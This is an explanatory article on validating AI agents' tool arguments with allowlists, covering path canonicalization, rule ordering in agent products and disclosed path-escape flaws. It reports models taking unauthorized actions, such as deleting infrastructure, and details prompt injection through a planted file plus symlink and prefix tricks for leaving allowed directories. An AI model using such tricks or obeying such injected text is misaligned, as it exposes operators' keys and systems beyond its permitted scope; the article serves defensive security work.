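# Deny-by-default validation of agent tool parameters: directory allowlists and the limits of input filtering

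## Tool calls and who chooses their values

An AI agent combines a language model with a program that turns the model's output into actions, such as reading a file, running a command or sending a payment. The program gives the model a set of named functions, called tools, and the model makes a tool call when it requests that one of them be run with particular values. Deny-by-default validation of tool parameters checks those values before the call runs and refuses the call unless they fall within limits that someone set beforehand. For tools that handle files, the most common limit is a list of allowed directories.

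A parameter is a named input of a tool, such as `path`. An argument is the value given to it in a particular call, such as `src/main.py`. Developers define the parameters when they write the tool. The model chooses the arguments while the agent is working, and often nobody looks at them before they take effect.

The running example is an agent that maintains a small software project with three tools: `read_file`, which takes a `path`; `write_file`, which takes a `path` and `content`; and `run_shell`, which takes a `command`. The operator (whoever runs the agent) wants it to work only inside the directory `/srv/agent/project`. The key used to deploy new versions of the software to production is on the same machine, in `/srv/agent/keys`. The agent runs under a user account that can read both directories, because the same account also handles deployments.

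### From the model's output to an effect

Suppose a user asks why the tests are failing, and the model needs to see a configuration file. The program has already sent the model a description of each tool, including its schema, a machine-readable statement of which parameters the tool takes and what type of value each one accepts. The schema for `read_file` requires a single parameter, `path`, which must be a string. The model produces something like this:

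```json
{"name": "read_file", "arguments": {"path": "config/test.yaml"}}
```

A tool call is only text until other software runs it. Anthropic's *How tool use works* states that "the model never runs anything on its own." *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents* (Adam, Lu and colleagues, 2026) calls the component that runs the call an interpreter and stresses that it is a regular, deterministic program. Validation is possible because ordinary code always runs between the model's output and any effect, and that code can refuse the call.

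The program first parses the request and checks the arguments against the schema. A call with no `path`, or with a number where the string belongs, fails here. The program then dispatches the call by looking up the tool's name and passing the arguments to the matching function. In the sample code of OpenAI's *Function calling*, dispatch is a plain branch on the name, with an error for any unrecognized name. The function then opens the file with the permissions of the process it runs in, so the file system receives a request from the agent's user account, with nothing to indicate that a model picked the path.

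The program then adds the file's contents to the conversation and runs the model again. The model either answers the user or outputs another tool call, and the loop repeats until it outputs no more calls. Each result becomes part of the model's input, so a sentence in a file read in one round can influence the path the model outputs in the next.

In the simplest agents, the tools are part of the same program, but in many others they are separate. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard that connects an agent's program, the client, to tool servers, which are separate programs that may come from other companies. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million monthly downloads of the protocol's software libraries, a fourfold increase within the year. Under the current specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), a client requests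 a server's list of tools and receives their names, descriptions and schemas. To use a tool, the client sends its name and arguments, and the server returns a result.

Under the specification, an unknown tool or a malformed request produces a protocol error. A well-formed request with an unacceptable value, such as a date in the past, produces an ordinary result with an error flag, which clients should pass to the model so that it can adjust the value and try again. A validator that rejects a path will therefore usually receive another call, perhaps with a slightly different path.

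### Why the values cannot be trusted

The better-known reason is prompt injection, in which text the model reads steers it toward an attacker's aim. A model receives its instructions and the material it reads as one stream of text and cannot reliably tell them apart. In the running example, an outside contributor might add a help file to the project with a paragraph asking AI agents to attach the deployment key to their next bug report. This attack requires no access to the machine, as long as the agent reads the file.

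How often this works depends heavily on the model and the test. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports OpenAI's figures for GPT-5.6 Sol. Attacks typed directly into the chat succeeded about 0.05% of the time, while instructions hidden in content an agent processes, such as emails, web pages, code repositories or tool responses, succeeded 3.77% of the time. Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 5 are better. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attack in 129 browser scenarios, and a success rate of 2.0% after 15 attempts in a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, down from 5.5% for the previous model.

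These are low numbers, but an attacker can usually try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 3.77% chance of success, twenty attempts would succeed at least once about 54% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, so this is only a rough guide. Cheaper models also do much worse. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) summarizes a test of 27 models in which injected text made a dangerous action look like a necessary step in the user's task. Fifteen flagship models attempted the unauthorized call in 19% of trials on average, and twelve cost-optimized models in 60%. These figures count attempts in a sandbox and shouldn't be compared with the developers' own numbers, because the tests differ. They do suggest that an operator who picks an inexpensive model for routine work shouldn't assume it resists injection as well as the best models do.

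Models can also choose wrong values without an attacker's influence. They misremember file names, confuse two similar projects, or decide that a task requires more than the user asked for. The security vendor NeuralTrust, summarizing OpenAI's June 2026 safety documentation, writes that OpenAI found GPT-5.6 Sol took unauthorized actions more often than its predecessor, including deleting infrastructure, and attributed this to the model's greater persistence. *Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026), a design for an agent runtime, treats the language model as an unreliable decision-maker that others can manipulate, not as a malicious party. A validator can reject a path outside the project whether the model was deceived or confused.

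### What a path names

People and models both get file paths wrong easily because the text of a path may not show where it leads.

An absolute path gives every step from the top of the file system, written `/`, as in `/srv/agent/project/config/test.yaml`. A relative path, such as `config/test.yaml`, starts from the working directory, a setting that each running process has. While the working directory is `/srv/agent/project`, the two paths lead to the same file. If an earlier shell command moved the working directory up to `/srv/agent`, and the file tools share that setting, a request to write `config/test.yaml` creates or overwrites a file outside the project, even though the same argument was safe before the move.

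In a file path, `..` means the parent directory, so `/srv/agent/project/../keys` resolves to `/srv/agent/keys`. This location is outside the permitted directory, `/srv/agent/project`, even though the original path begins with that directory's name.

A symbolic link is a file system entry that redirects to another path. If someone creates a link called `shared` inside the project and points it at `/srv/agent/keys`, then `/srv/agent/project/shared/deploy.pem` leads to the production key. That path contains no `..` step and no mention of `keys`, and nobody can tell where it leads without checking the file system on the machine that holds the link. Links also have many innocent uses, so the presence of one doesn't by itself make a project suspect.

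### Available, well-typed, permitted

Suppose the model calls `read_file` with the path `/srv/agent/keys/deploy.pem`. The call passes a check for tool availability, because the agent needs to read files to do its job, and a check for argument type, because the path is a string, as the schema requires. Neither check determines whether this agent may read this file. If the program checks nothing else, it opens the file and the key enters the conversation.

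The confusion is understandable, since developers put effort into the first two checks and both look like security controls. OpenAI, for instance, offers a setting that restricts the model to a subset of its tools, and a "strict mode" that makes the arguments adhere to the schema. Both are useful, and an agent that never needs a shell is safer without one. But strict mode wouldn't block the path to the key, because that path is a valid argument under the schema.

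Mellafe Zuvic examined the public source code of three widely known toolkits for building agents (LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit) to see what checks they run between a model's request and its execution. All three limited which tools the model could use, but none checked the concrete values against a policy by default. Using a mock payment system, he sent a scripted call through LangChain's normal dispatch to change a merchant's payout account to an attacker's, and the call succeeded. When he put a check against a list of verified accounts in front of the same tool, it blocked the identical call before the tool ran. Because the model's output was scripted, the demonstration shows how the framework handles a bad call but doesn't measure how often models make one. The frameworks let developers add such checks, and he presents the gap as a design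 default that leaves the work to them, not as a vulnerability in any one product.

A schema can do a little more than check types. It can restrict a parameter to a short list, such as "celsius" or "fahrenheit" for a weather tool, and the latest MCP revision lets tool authors use the full JSON Schema language, including conditions and combinations of rules. An author could require that `path` begin with `/srv/agent/project/`. This would block the direct request for the key, but it would accept the path with the two dots and the one through the link, because a schema checks only the string. The tool's author is also usually the wrong person to set this rule, because someone writing a general-purpose file tool doesn't know which directories a particular operator wants to allow.

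Sometimes it is best not to let the model choose a value at all. OpenAI advises developers not to make the model fill in arguments they already know. For example, if the program already has the number of the order a customer is looking at, the refund tool shouldn't have a parameter for it. If the agent in the example only ever needed one configuration file, a `read_test_config` tool with no parameters would leave nothing to validate. But a maintenance agent has to open files that nobody can list in advance, so its tool still needs the `path` parameter.

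### Where a check can sit

The enforcement point is the code that receives a proposed tool call and decides whether it runs. It can go in several places in an agent system, and the information available to it depends on where it is.

The first is the agent runtime, the program that drives the loop. It has access to the tool's name, the arguments, the user's identity and the conversation so far, and it can pause to ask a person. In Jin and colleagues' design, every request passes through a decision function that returns allow, deny or prompt, and the runtime records the decision and reports any refusal to the model. If the runtime is on a different machine from the files, however, it cannot check where a symbolic link points. It also cannot check some calls before they run. When Anthropic runs a tool such as web search on its own servers, the operator's program normally receives a record of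 the call after it has finished.

A gateway is a program on the network between clients and tool servers, and it gives a company one place to control many agents. The July 2026 revision of MCP made this easier. According to the project's release announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026), each request sent over the web now carries the tool's name in a header, so a gateway can authorize calls by tool name without opening the message body. The arguments stay in the body unless the tool's author has marked a parameter to be copied into a header too. A gateway that relies on the standard headers can therefore detect a call to `read_file`, but not which file the agent is requesting. A gateway also can't inspect traffic between an agent and a tool server that runs on the same machine and communicates with it directly.

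The tool server is closer to where a call takes effect. It has the final arguments and, for a file tool, usually the file system, so it can find out where a path really leads. The MCP specification requires servers to validate all inputs and implement access controls, but a server may not comply, which is why Adam and colleagues treat third-party servers as untrusted. MCP also had a feature called roots, which let a client tell a server which directories to work in. Van Gent (2026) notes in *Deprecate Roots, Sampling, and Logging*, the proposal that led to the feature's retirement, that roots were only "informational guidance" and that servers did not have to respect them. Setting `/srv/agent/project` as a root therefore did not guarantee that a server would stay inside that directory.

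The operating system comes last. It handles every attempt to open a file and can confine a whole process to certain directories, which is called sandboxing. It has no information about tool calls or what the user wanted, but it can check which files a program actually opens. This matters most for `run_shell`, whose single argument is a shell command that may open any number of files without naming them in a `path` parameter.

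Mellafe Zuvic argues that the location of the check does not affect security, provided that every call with side effects passes through it and the model cannot alter the policy. This seems right for his payout accounts, because any machine can compare an account number against a list. Paths are harder to check because what a path refers to depends on the working directory and links on a particular machine at a particular moment, and a check that runs elsewhere must rely on assumptions about both.

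## Deny by default and lists of permitted values

Deny by default means refusing a call unless something explicitly permits it. The rule is much older than AI agents. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) includes it, under the name "fail-safe defaults", among eight design principles for software that guards stored data, and credits it to E. Glaser, who had suggested it ten years earlier. The paper recommends basing access decisions "on permission rather than exclusion", wording that Levchenko (2017) reproduces in *Principles* for a university course on computer security.

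Their main argument is that a faulty mechanism for granting permission usually refuses something it should have allowed, and the person who needed access notices quickly. A faulty mechanism for excluding people, however, usually allows something it should have refused, and nobody doing ordinary work has a reason to notice. In the running example, if the operator forgets to list a directory of test data, the agent's next attempt to read it fails and the operator soon finds out. If the operator instead uses a list of forbidden directories and omits `/srv/agent/keys`, the agent works normally, and the operator may discover the omission only after the key has leaked.

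Refusal isn't always the safe outcome. Massacci, in *Is ‘deny access’ a valid ‘fail-safe default’ principle for building security*, argues that denying access by default may no longer be sufficient for connected devices, cars and planes. A brake that ignores a command isn't obviously safer than one that obeys it. The problem is milder for file tools, but an agent can still leave a project broken if it deletes an old configuration file and is then refused permission to write the replacement.

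### What an incomplete list costs

An allowlist is a list of permitted values, and a validator that uses one rejects everything else. A denylist is a list of forbidden values, and a validator that uses one accepts everything else. Both give the same result for any value that someone considered and classified correctly. A value that nobody foresaw is on neither list, so a validator with an allowlist rejects it and one with a denylist accepts it.

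Many products combine an allowlist, A, with a denylist, D. If a value must be in A and not in D, the permitted set can never be larger than A. For example, an operator could allow the project directory but forbid one private subdirectory. Forgetting to forbid a second private subdirectory would expose its files, but nothing outside the project.

A combination can also amount to a denylist. Deno, a program that runs JavaScript outside the browser, lets its user allow all file reads and then deny reads in `/etc`, where Linux keeps system settings. Although the command includes the word "allow", it permits reading every file outside `/etc`, including files the user never considered.

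*One Goal, Many Commands* (Chen and Lin, 2026) measures how incomplete denylists are in practice. The study collected 1,709 denylists, with 13,332 rules in total, from public projects that use one of three coding agents. These lists forbid shell commands, not paths. The researchers defined an operation by its effect on the system, such as deleting a file or printing its contents, and counted a list as incomplete for an operation if it blocked one command with that effect but missed another. A language model proposed the candidate commands, and the researchers ran each one in a sandbox to check that it had the effect.

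Across seven file operations, between 69.0% and 98.6% of the lists that blocked an operation blocked it only partly. Fully blocking file reads would take 217 more entries on average. Lists from popular projects were sometimes more complete, but at every level of popularity, more than 44.4% were incomplete. Two causes had statistical support: people overlook less common commands, and they leave versatile commands off the list because they need them for other things. Commands that could perform several of the operations bypassed a median of 664 lists, compared with 281 for commands that could perform only one.

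The study assumes that a list with one rule against an operation is meant to prevent that operation entirely. Someone who blocks the usual command for deleting directories may only want to catch careless mistakes, and a short list may do that well. It does much less against an attacker, who needs only one command that the list misses. Attackers can often read the list, since many projects publish it with their source code.

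An incomplete allowlist blocks legitimate work, and how much it blocks depends on the kind of value. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) describes a system that builds allowlists from an agent's earlier benign runs. The system lists values only for arguments drawn from a finite or slowly changing pool, such as recipients, accounts and file references. It leaves out message bodies and web addresses, which change with every call.

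People and agents create new files in a software project every day, so operators usually list directories instead of individual files. The entry `/srv/agent/project` covers the files in that directory, including ones that don't exist yet, so the operator rarely has to update it. However, the operator also approves files without having considered them. The validator permits an unforeseen file inside a listed directory, just as it would under a denylist.

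### The decision rule

A tool call consists of a tool name t and a set of arguments a, where a(k) is the value for parameter k. The operator's policy contains a set T of listed tools. For each listed tool it names the constrained parameters, K(t), and for each of those a permitted set, P(t, k). The basic rule is:

```text
Allow the call (t, a) only if
  1. t ∈ T, and
  2. for every k in K(t), a(k) exists and a(k) ∈ P(t, k), and
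  3. no error occurs while evaluating conditions 1 and 2.
Otherwise refuse.
```

In the running example, T contains `read_file` and `write_file`. The policy constrains only their `path` parameter, so `content` can be anything. The permitted set for `path` is everything inside `/srv/agent/project`, though deciding whether a path belongs to that set is a separate problem. T doesn't contain `run_shell`, so the validator refuses every shell command.

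Condition 1 alone provides little protection if an attacker can get what they want from a permitted tool. In *Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Ameur, Mendes and Bouzefrane (2026) built a synthetic benchmark of 200 attacks that each corrupt an argument without changing the choice of tool. A list of permitted tool names stopped none of them.

Condition 3 makes the check fail closed, meaning that it refuses the call if the check itself goes wrong. A check that fails open would permit the call. *Before the Tool Call* (2026) includes the same requirement in its formal definition of authorization. The function must return a refusal if the agent's credentials are invalid, expired or suspended, or if the policy is unavailable. The paper also requires the same inputs to produce the same decision, with no model inference during the evaluation. However, when checks fail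 closed, an outage of the policy server stops every agent that depends on it.

The rule looks simple, but four kinds of unusual input show how much depends on the details.

**An omitted parameter.** Suppose a search tool has an optional `path` parameter and searches the whole machine if a call leaves it out. Such a call fails condition 2 because a(path) doesn't exist, but a validator that checks only the values it receives would permit it. *AgentTrustCI* (Gupta, 2026) presents a tool for testing recorded agent runs before a release. The tool compares a parameter with its permitted values only if the parameter has a value, so the policy's writer must separately require it to be present. Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, states that a deny rule on a parameter never matches a call that omits that parameter, even if the rule covers every possible value.

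Filling in the tool's default values before the check lets the validator and the tool work with the same arguments. This is a better fix than refusing every call that omits a parameter, which would break calls that rely on a harmless default.

The rule as written doesn't restrict extra parameters, because condition 2 covers only the parameters that the policy names. Suppose a new version of `write_file` gains an optional `backup_path`, to which it copies the old contents before overwriting them. A call with a permitted `path` and a `backup_path` anywhere on the machine would pass. The algorithm that Mellafe Zuvic published for his validator has the same gap. Gupta's test suite deliberately includes a case in which a checker should accept an extra parameter that is neither required nor forbidden.

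A stricter policy adds a fourth condition, that the policy must name the parameter for every argument in the call, even parameters like `content` that the operator leaves unrestricted. Schema validation only partly enforces this. It can reject a parameter that the model invented, but it would accept `backup_path` because that parameter is in the new schema.

If P(t, k) is empty, the validator correctly refuses every call to that tool, because no value belongs to the set. If K(t) is empty, condition 2 is true automatically because there is nothing to check, and the validator permits the tool with any arguments, even though the two settings look almost alike in a configuration file. Gupta's checker treats an empty list of permitted tools as no restriction. That is a reasonable convenience for writing tests, but in a live validator, a policy file that loaded as blank would permit every tool.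 The validator should require an explicit marker for "unrestricted" and treat anything empty or missing as a refusal.

For a payment, the permitted set is a range from zero to some ceiling. The natural check, which refuses any amount greater than the ceiling, lets through a special value called NaN ("not a number"). NaN is part of the standard format for decimal numbers, and every greater-than or less-than comparison with it is false. An early version of Mellafe Zuvic's validator had this fault. He fixed it by having the code permit an amount only if it is a finite number between zero and the ceiling, so a false comparison now causes the code to refuse the amount. The fix illustrates Saltzer and Schroeder's point that their principle applies to the implementation of a mechanism as well as its outward behavior.

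### ScopeGate

ScopeGate, Mellafe Zuvic's validator, blocked the payout change described earlier. Its algorithm is short, and Mellafe Zuvic reports both its tests and its limits.

Mellafe Zuvic built it to close the gap he had found in the three agent toolkits. LangChain's callbacks run around each tool call, but they are meant for observation and cannot reliably block the call. LlamaIndex looks up the tool by name and passes on whatever arguments the model supplied. Stripe's toolkit restricts the available actions and relies on an access key with limited scope, but within those limits it forwards whatever amount, currency and customer the model supplied. He describes the result as a confused deputy, a program that is led to use its authority for someone who lacks that authority.

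ScopeGate runs between the model's request and the tool, and no language model takes part in its decision. It goes through these steps in order:

1. Refuse if the policy doesn't list the tool.
2. For each parameter that has a permitted set, refuse if the value isn't in the set.
3. If the tool moves money, refuse unless the amount is finite and between zero and the ceiling.
4. If the tool has side effects and the policy asks for an idempotency key, refuse unless the trusted context supplies one. (This is an identifier that lets the receiving system recognize a repeated request, so that a looping agent doesn't pay twice.)
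5. Permit the call.

An error at any step leads to a refusal. The payout call failed at step 2, where the permitted set held a single verified account.

Mellafe Zuvic first tested ScopeGate on 48 fixed inputs, including account names with altered capitalization or lookalike characters, values of the wrong type, misspelled tool names and strange amounts. The final version permitted none of them. These tests also exposed the NaN fault. He then had another model, GLM-5.2, attack ScopeGate for 40 rounds, feeding ScopeGate's reasons for refusal back to it. ScopeGate refused all 29 unauthorized attempts and permitted the two legitimate calls. The other nine outputs were malformed. In a simulated payment agent, the language model Latam-GPT attempted an unauthorized payout in all ten trials, and ScopeGate refused every one.

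These zeros are not very surprising. If the code correctly checks whether a string matches the one permitted value, it will reject every other string, however cleverly constructed. The tests are mainly evidence that the code works as intended, which the NaN fault shows is worth checking.

The evidence on legitimate work is weaker. ScopeGate allowed all ten benign calls, but a system that wrongly refuses 25% of such calls would still allow ten in a row about 6% of the time. A list of permitted values is also much easier to write for a small, fixed payment task than for open-ended software maintenance.

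Mellafe Zuvic states that ScopeGate doesn't prevent prompt injection or control what the model writes to a user, and that it covers only the tools that go through it. He leaves longer attacks, timing attacks and policy poisoning in multi-agent systems to future work. He also requires that the policy stay fixed for the whole conversation and that no part of it come from a model, even indirectly. An operator who doesn't meet these conditions can't rely on the test results.

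### When rules overlap

ScopeGate has only one kind of rule, so it doesn't need to define which kind takes precedence. Most products have three kinds. A deny rule blocks a call, an allow rule lets it run without interruption, and an ask rule requires a person's approval. One call can match several of them.

Claude Code checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules. The first match decides, and a more specific rule gets no priority over a broader one. Docker Agent, a program for building and running agents, checks deny rules first, then allow rules, then ask rules, according to Docker's *Permissions*. An allow rule therefore takes precedence over an ask rule that matches the same call.

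Suppose the operator allows `write_file` anywhere in `/srv/agent/project`, but adds an ask rule for `/srv/agent/project/deploy`, which holds the instructions for releasing new versions. The model then calls `write_file` with the path `/srv/agent/project/deploy/release.yaml`. Both rules match. With equivalent rules in each product's configuration file, the results are:

| | Claude Code | Docker Agent |
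| --- | --- | --- |
| Order of rules | deny, ask, allow | deny, allow, ask |
| First match | the ask rule for `deploy` | the allow rule for the project |
| Result | waits for approval | writes the file |

An operator who moved from Claude Code to Docker Agent and translated every rule faithfully would lose the approval step without seeing an error message. Docker advises narrowing or removing the allow rule wherever confirmation is necessary. According to OpenAI's documentation, its coding agent, Codex, applies the most restrictive decision among all matching rules, so order doesn't matter. For this call, Codex would produce the same result as Claude Code.

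Docker's order is useful because it guarantees that an allow rule stops the interruptions. But someone who writes a narrow ask rule inside a broad allow rule almost certainly intends an exception, and Docker's order discards it. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026), a catalogue of design decisions for the program around a model, includes the principle that nothing later in the process may turn a refusal or an ask rule into permission. Joshi also holds that refusals should come first, but reports that the author's own program doesn't yet manage this in every case.

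Claude Code and Docker Agent both apply deny rules first, and neither lets an allow rule make an exception to one. So an operator can't create deny by default by writing a rule that denies everything and then adding allow rules for the exceptions, because the deny rule would block those too. The default has to come from how the program handles a call that matches no rule.

### When "not on the list" means "ask"

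Many products ask the user to approve a call that matches no rule. In Claude Code, an allow rule lets the agent use a tool without manual approval. In Manual mode, Claude Code usually prompts the user before running a shell command that no rule covers, unless it recognizes the command as read-only. It also prompts when it can't fully parse a command, whereas the basic decision rule would refuse.

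In Docker Agent, a separate setting called the safety mode determines what happens to a call that matches no rule. The "strict" mode prompts for approval, the "autonomous" mode permits the call, and the "restricted" mode refuses it unless the program has labeled it safe. The same rules can therefore deny or allow by default, depending on the mode. Docker warns that permissions "should not be relied upon as a security boundary" for untrusted agents and recommends a sandbox instead.

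Strict refusal can block a lot of useful work, which is why a validator might ask the user instead. In one experiment, Ameur and colleagues gave their validator 30 attacks and 30 legitimate tasks involving network addresses, some of which it couldn't match to an approved service. When it refused whenever it was unsure, it stopped every attack but completed only 14 of the legitimate tasks. When it asked the user, it also stopped every attack and completed 28. A version that failed open completed the same 14 as strict refusal and let five attacks through.

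The good result for asking assumes that the user always answers correctly. In another of their tests, 40 of 50 attacks ended in a question to the user, and the researchers counted these as blocked. A user who approved everything would have let all 40 through. Chen and Lin cite data showing that users accept 93% of approval requests, and conclude that the category of calls that need approval largely becomes a second allowlist. The figure doesn't prove this by itself, because most of those requests may have deserved approval. But it does mean that a malicious request is likely to arrive after many harmless ones, when the user may not be reading carefully.

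Asking a person to approve a call is compatible with deny by default, since the call doesn't run until they permit it. But the permission then comes from that person's judgment in the moment rather than from a limit set beforehand, so the protection is only as good as their judgment.

Asking also requires a person to answer. If an agent runs overnight on a schedule, a question may go unanswered until morning, or indefinitely. Joshi recommends that an unattended agent immediately refuse anything that would otherwise lead to a question, and state that nobody was there to answer. Docker's restricted mode serves a similar purpose. The worst alternative is to let the agent answer its own questions. *AC4A* (2026), an access control system for agents, includes an experimental mode in which a language model works out the missing permissions and grants them automatically. Its documentation describes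 that mode as "not secure at all" apart from the log it leaves.

### The argument for allowlists

The case for putting an allowlist in front of an agent's tools is that it limits the possible harm whatever the model outputs. The conclusion depends on four premises:

1. The check and the tool agree on what each value refers to.
2. Every route to the protected resource goes through the check.
3. The party that the list restricts can't change the list.
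4. Every permitted value is acceptable in every call that could carry it.

Suppose an attacker completely controls the model and can make it output any call. By premise 2, the call must pass the check to affect a protected resource. If the call fails, it can't affect the resource. If it passes, the value is on the current list, which by premise 3 is still the list the operator approved. By premise 1, the tool acts on the same thing the check examined. So the call can only affect something the operator listed, and by premise 4 that effect is acceptable.

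If the premises hold, the operator doesn't need to know how often prompt injection succeeds, because an attack that succeeds every time can do no more than one that succeeds once in a thousand attempts. This is the main advantage of validation over training a model to behave well. However, the guarantee fails if any premise is false, no matter how carefully the operator wrote the list.

The running example shows how each premise can fail. Premise 1 is false if the check reads only the text of a path, because the check then approves `/srv/agent/project/shared/deploy.pem` as a project file and the tool follows the `shared` link to the production key.

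If the operator adds `run_shell` to the permitted tools and leaves its `command` parameter unconstrained, the agent can read the key without using `read_file`, and premise 2 is false. Saltzer and Schroeder addressed this with a separate principle, complete mediation, which requires a check on every access to every object. They also advised skepticism toward any proposal to save time by remembering the result of an earlier check, since the permission may have changed.

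If the policy file is inside `/srv/agent/project`, `write_file` can change it. One permitted call can add `/srv/agent/keys` to the list, and the next can read the key. Premise 3 is then false, even though the validator applied its rules correctly both times.

Premise 4 is different because it can fail even when all the software works perfectly. Suppose the user asks the agent to fix a test, and it overwrites the production settings instead. The settings file is inside the project, which the operator listed, so the validator correctly permits the call. Whether premise 4 holds depends on what the operator wants and how much each entry covers. A list that contains one verified bank account comes close to satisfying it, at least if the limit on the amount is sensible. A directory with thousands of files almost never does, because some files are fine to read but not to change, and others are fine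 to change only when the user asks.

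## Deciding whether a path lies inside an allowed directory

When an operator adds `/srv/agent/project` to the allowlist, the validator must check whether each path leads into that directory. The first premise of the argument for allowlists holds for paths only if the validator's result matches where the file system resolves the path.

Containment means that a path leads to something inside a given directory, which depends on the file the operating system reaches, not on the text of the path. For a path p, real(p) is the location the operating system reaches after applying the working directory, taking each `..` step and following each link. The path p is contained in a directory D if real(D) is real(p) or one of the directories above it. D is resolved in the same way as p because the operator may have listed it by a path that goes through a link.

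Canonicalization computes real(p), the standard form of a path p with links and relative steps resolved. Most programming languages provide a function for this, often named `realpath`. The function must consult the file system and usually fails if the file doesn't exist yet, so developers are tempted to compare paths as text instead.

### Four versions of the check

Suppose `/srv/agent` also contains a directory named `project-old`, which holds last year's settings, and a link named `current`, which points to the project. The link `shared` inside the project still points to `/srv/agent/keys`, and the working directory is the project.

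The simplest check permits a path if its text begins with `/srv/agent/project`. It wrongly permits paths that start with that prefix but use `..` to leave the project, and it wrongly refuses relative paths to files inside the project, such as `config/test.yaml`.

A better version joins a relative path to the working directory and resolves the `..` steps before comparing the text. It handles both of those cases but still permits everything in `project-old`, because that directory's path begins with the project's full path.

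To fix this, the check can split both paths at the slashes and compare whole components. The allowed directory has the components `srv`, `agent` and `project`. The other path's third component is `project-old`, not `project`, so the check refuses the path. The link to the keys still gets through. To stop it, the check must canonicalize both paths before comparing their components.

| Path in the call | Leads | String prefix | Relative steps removed | Whole components | Links resolved |
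| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| `/srv/agent/project/config/test.yaml` | inside | permit | permit | permit | permit |
| `config/test.yaml` | inside | refuse (wrong) | permit | permit | permit |
| `/srv/agent/project/../keys/deploy.pem` | outside | permit (wrong) | refuse | refuse | refuse |
| `/srv/agent/project-old/settings.yaml` | outside | permit (wrong) | permit (wrong) | refuse | refuse |
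| `/srv/agent/project/shared/deploy.pem` | outside | permit (wrong) | permit (wrong) | permit (wrong) | refuse |
| `/srv/agent/current/config/test.yaml` | inside | refuse (wrong) | refuse (wrong) | refuse (wrong) | permit |

For files that already exist, the finished check is short:

```text
inside(path, directory, working_directory):
    if path is relative:
        path = working_directory + "/" + path
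    p = components(canonicalize(path))
    d = components(canonicalize(directory))
    return length(p) >= length(d)
           and the first length(d) components of p equal d
Any error refuses the call.
```

The working directory here must be that of the process that will open the file, which may not be the validator's own.

The finished check canonicalizes the path without first removing `..` steps from the text, because removing them can change which file the path refers to. For example, removing `shared/..` from `shared/../notes.txt` leaves `notes.txt`, which is in the project. But `shared` is a link to `/srv/agent/keys`, so the operating system follows the link, moves up to the parent of `keys`, and reaches `/srv/agent/notes.txt`, which is outside the project. A canonicalization function resolves links and `..` steps in order, as the operating system does.

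It is also safest for the tool to open the canonical path that the validator approved, not the argument that the model supplied. If the tool processes the original argument again, for example by decoding characters that the validator left encoded, it may open a different file. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (He, Patel and Wang, 2026) draws this lesson from CVE-2025-68145, a publicly disclosed vulnerability in mcp-server-git, Anthropic's MCP server for the version control program Git. An operator can restrict the server to one repository, but versions before 2025.12.17 did not properly enforce that restriction on the path argument. The actual mistake may have been cruder than the lesson suggests, because the code that Kennedy (2026) reproduces in *Classic Vulnerabilities Meet AI Infrastructure* takes the path straight from the arguments without comparing it to anything.

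### Two flaws in the MCP Filesystem server

The MCP Filesystem server is a reference implementation from Anthropic that gives agents tools for reading and writing files. The operator supplies a list of allowed directories when starting the server, which checks every path against that list. Beber's *EscapeRoute* describes two ways to bypass this check. The security company Cymulate reported them on March 30, 2025, and a patch followed on July 1. The vulnerability database OSV lists the fixed versions as 0.6.4 and 2025.7.01.

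OSV's *CVE-2025-53110* (2025) describes the flaw in the table's fourth row. The server made each path absolute and removed the relative steps, then tested whether the resulting string began with an allowed directory's path. A sibling directory whose name started with the allowed directory's name therefore passed, and the agent could list, read and write files there. Such siblings are common because people copy a directory and add `-old`, `-backup` or a date to the name, and the copies may contain things since removed from the original.

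The fix is to compare whole path components. Comparing strings also works if the path must either equal the allowed directory or begin with that directory followed by a slash. The developer then has to strip any trailing slash from the operator's entry, or the check will require two slashes in a row and reject every path.

OSV's *CVE-2025-53109* (2025) concerns links. The server did resolve them, and it correctly found when a link led outside. The code that Beber published, simplified here, then lost the result:

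```text
try:
    real = canonicalize(path)
    if real is outside the allowed directories:
        raise an "access denied" error
    return real
if any error occurs:
    # meant for new files, which have no canonical path yet
    parent = canonicalize(the directory part of path)
    if parent is outside the allowed directories:
        raise an "access denied" error
    return path
```

The second half of this code was meant for files that the agent is about to create. But the refusal in the first half is also an error, so the second half caught it and treated the forbidden file as a new one. It then checked the directory that held the link, found that directory was allowed, and returned the original path. The tool opened that path and followed the link.

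The fault affected only paths whose last component was a link. In the running example, the server would still have refused `/srv/agent/project/shared/deploy.pem`, because its parent, `shared`, resolves to `/srv/agent/keys`. But the server would have accepted a link placed directly in the project that pointed to the key file. Tests that covered only linked directories would have missed the fault.

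Beber combined the flaws to read a protected system file, and showed that an attacker who could write files anywhere might also be able to run code, because an operating system runs certain files automatically when a user logs in. During the tests, Claude rechecked its list of allowed directories, noticed that it had been working outside them, and remarked that this might be a security vulnerability, but the server had already carried out the request.

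To fix this, the code should raise the refusal where the new-file branch can't catch it, and should enter that branch only when the error is that nothing exists at the path. It should refuse the call on any other error, such as a lack of permission.

### Files that do not exist yet

The AI code editor Cursor had a related fault a year later. According to *CVE-2026-50549 Detail* in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), Cursor's agent canonicalized the target before each write to confirm that it was inside the workspace. If canonicalization failed, the agent fell back to the original path, which could be a link leading outside the workspace, and wrote without asking for approval. GitHub rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10, partly because a write outside the workspace could replace the program that confined the agent's shell commands. Cato Networks (2026) reports that version 3.0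 fixed the flaw. The same version also fixed CVE-2026-50548, a flaw in how the agent could set a command's working directory (INCIBE, *CVE-2026-50548*, 2026).

The Filesystem server resolved the path correctly but then discarded the result. In Cursor, resolution failed and the code continued with the unresolved path. Cursor's check therefore fails open, as described in the third condition of the decision rule. The general repair is to refuse the path whenever canonicalization fails.

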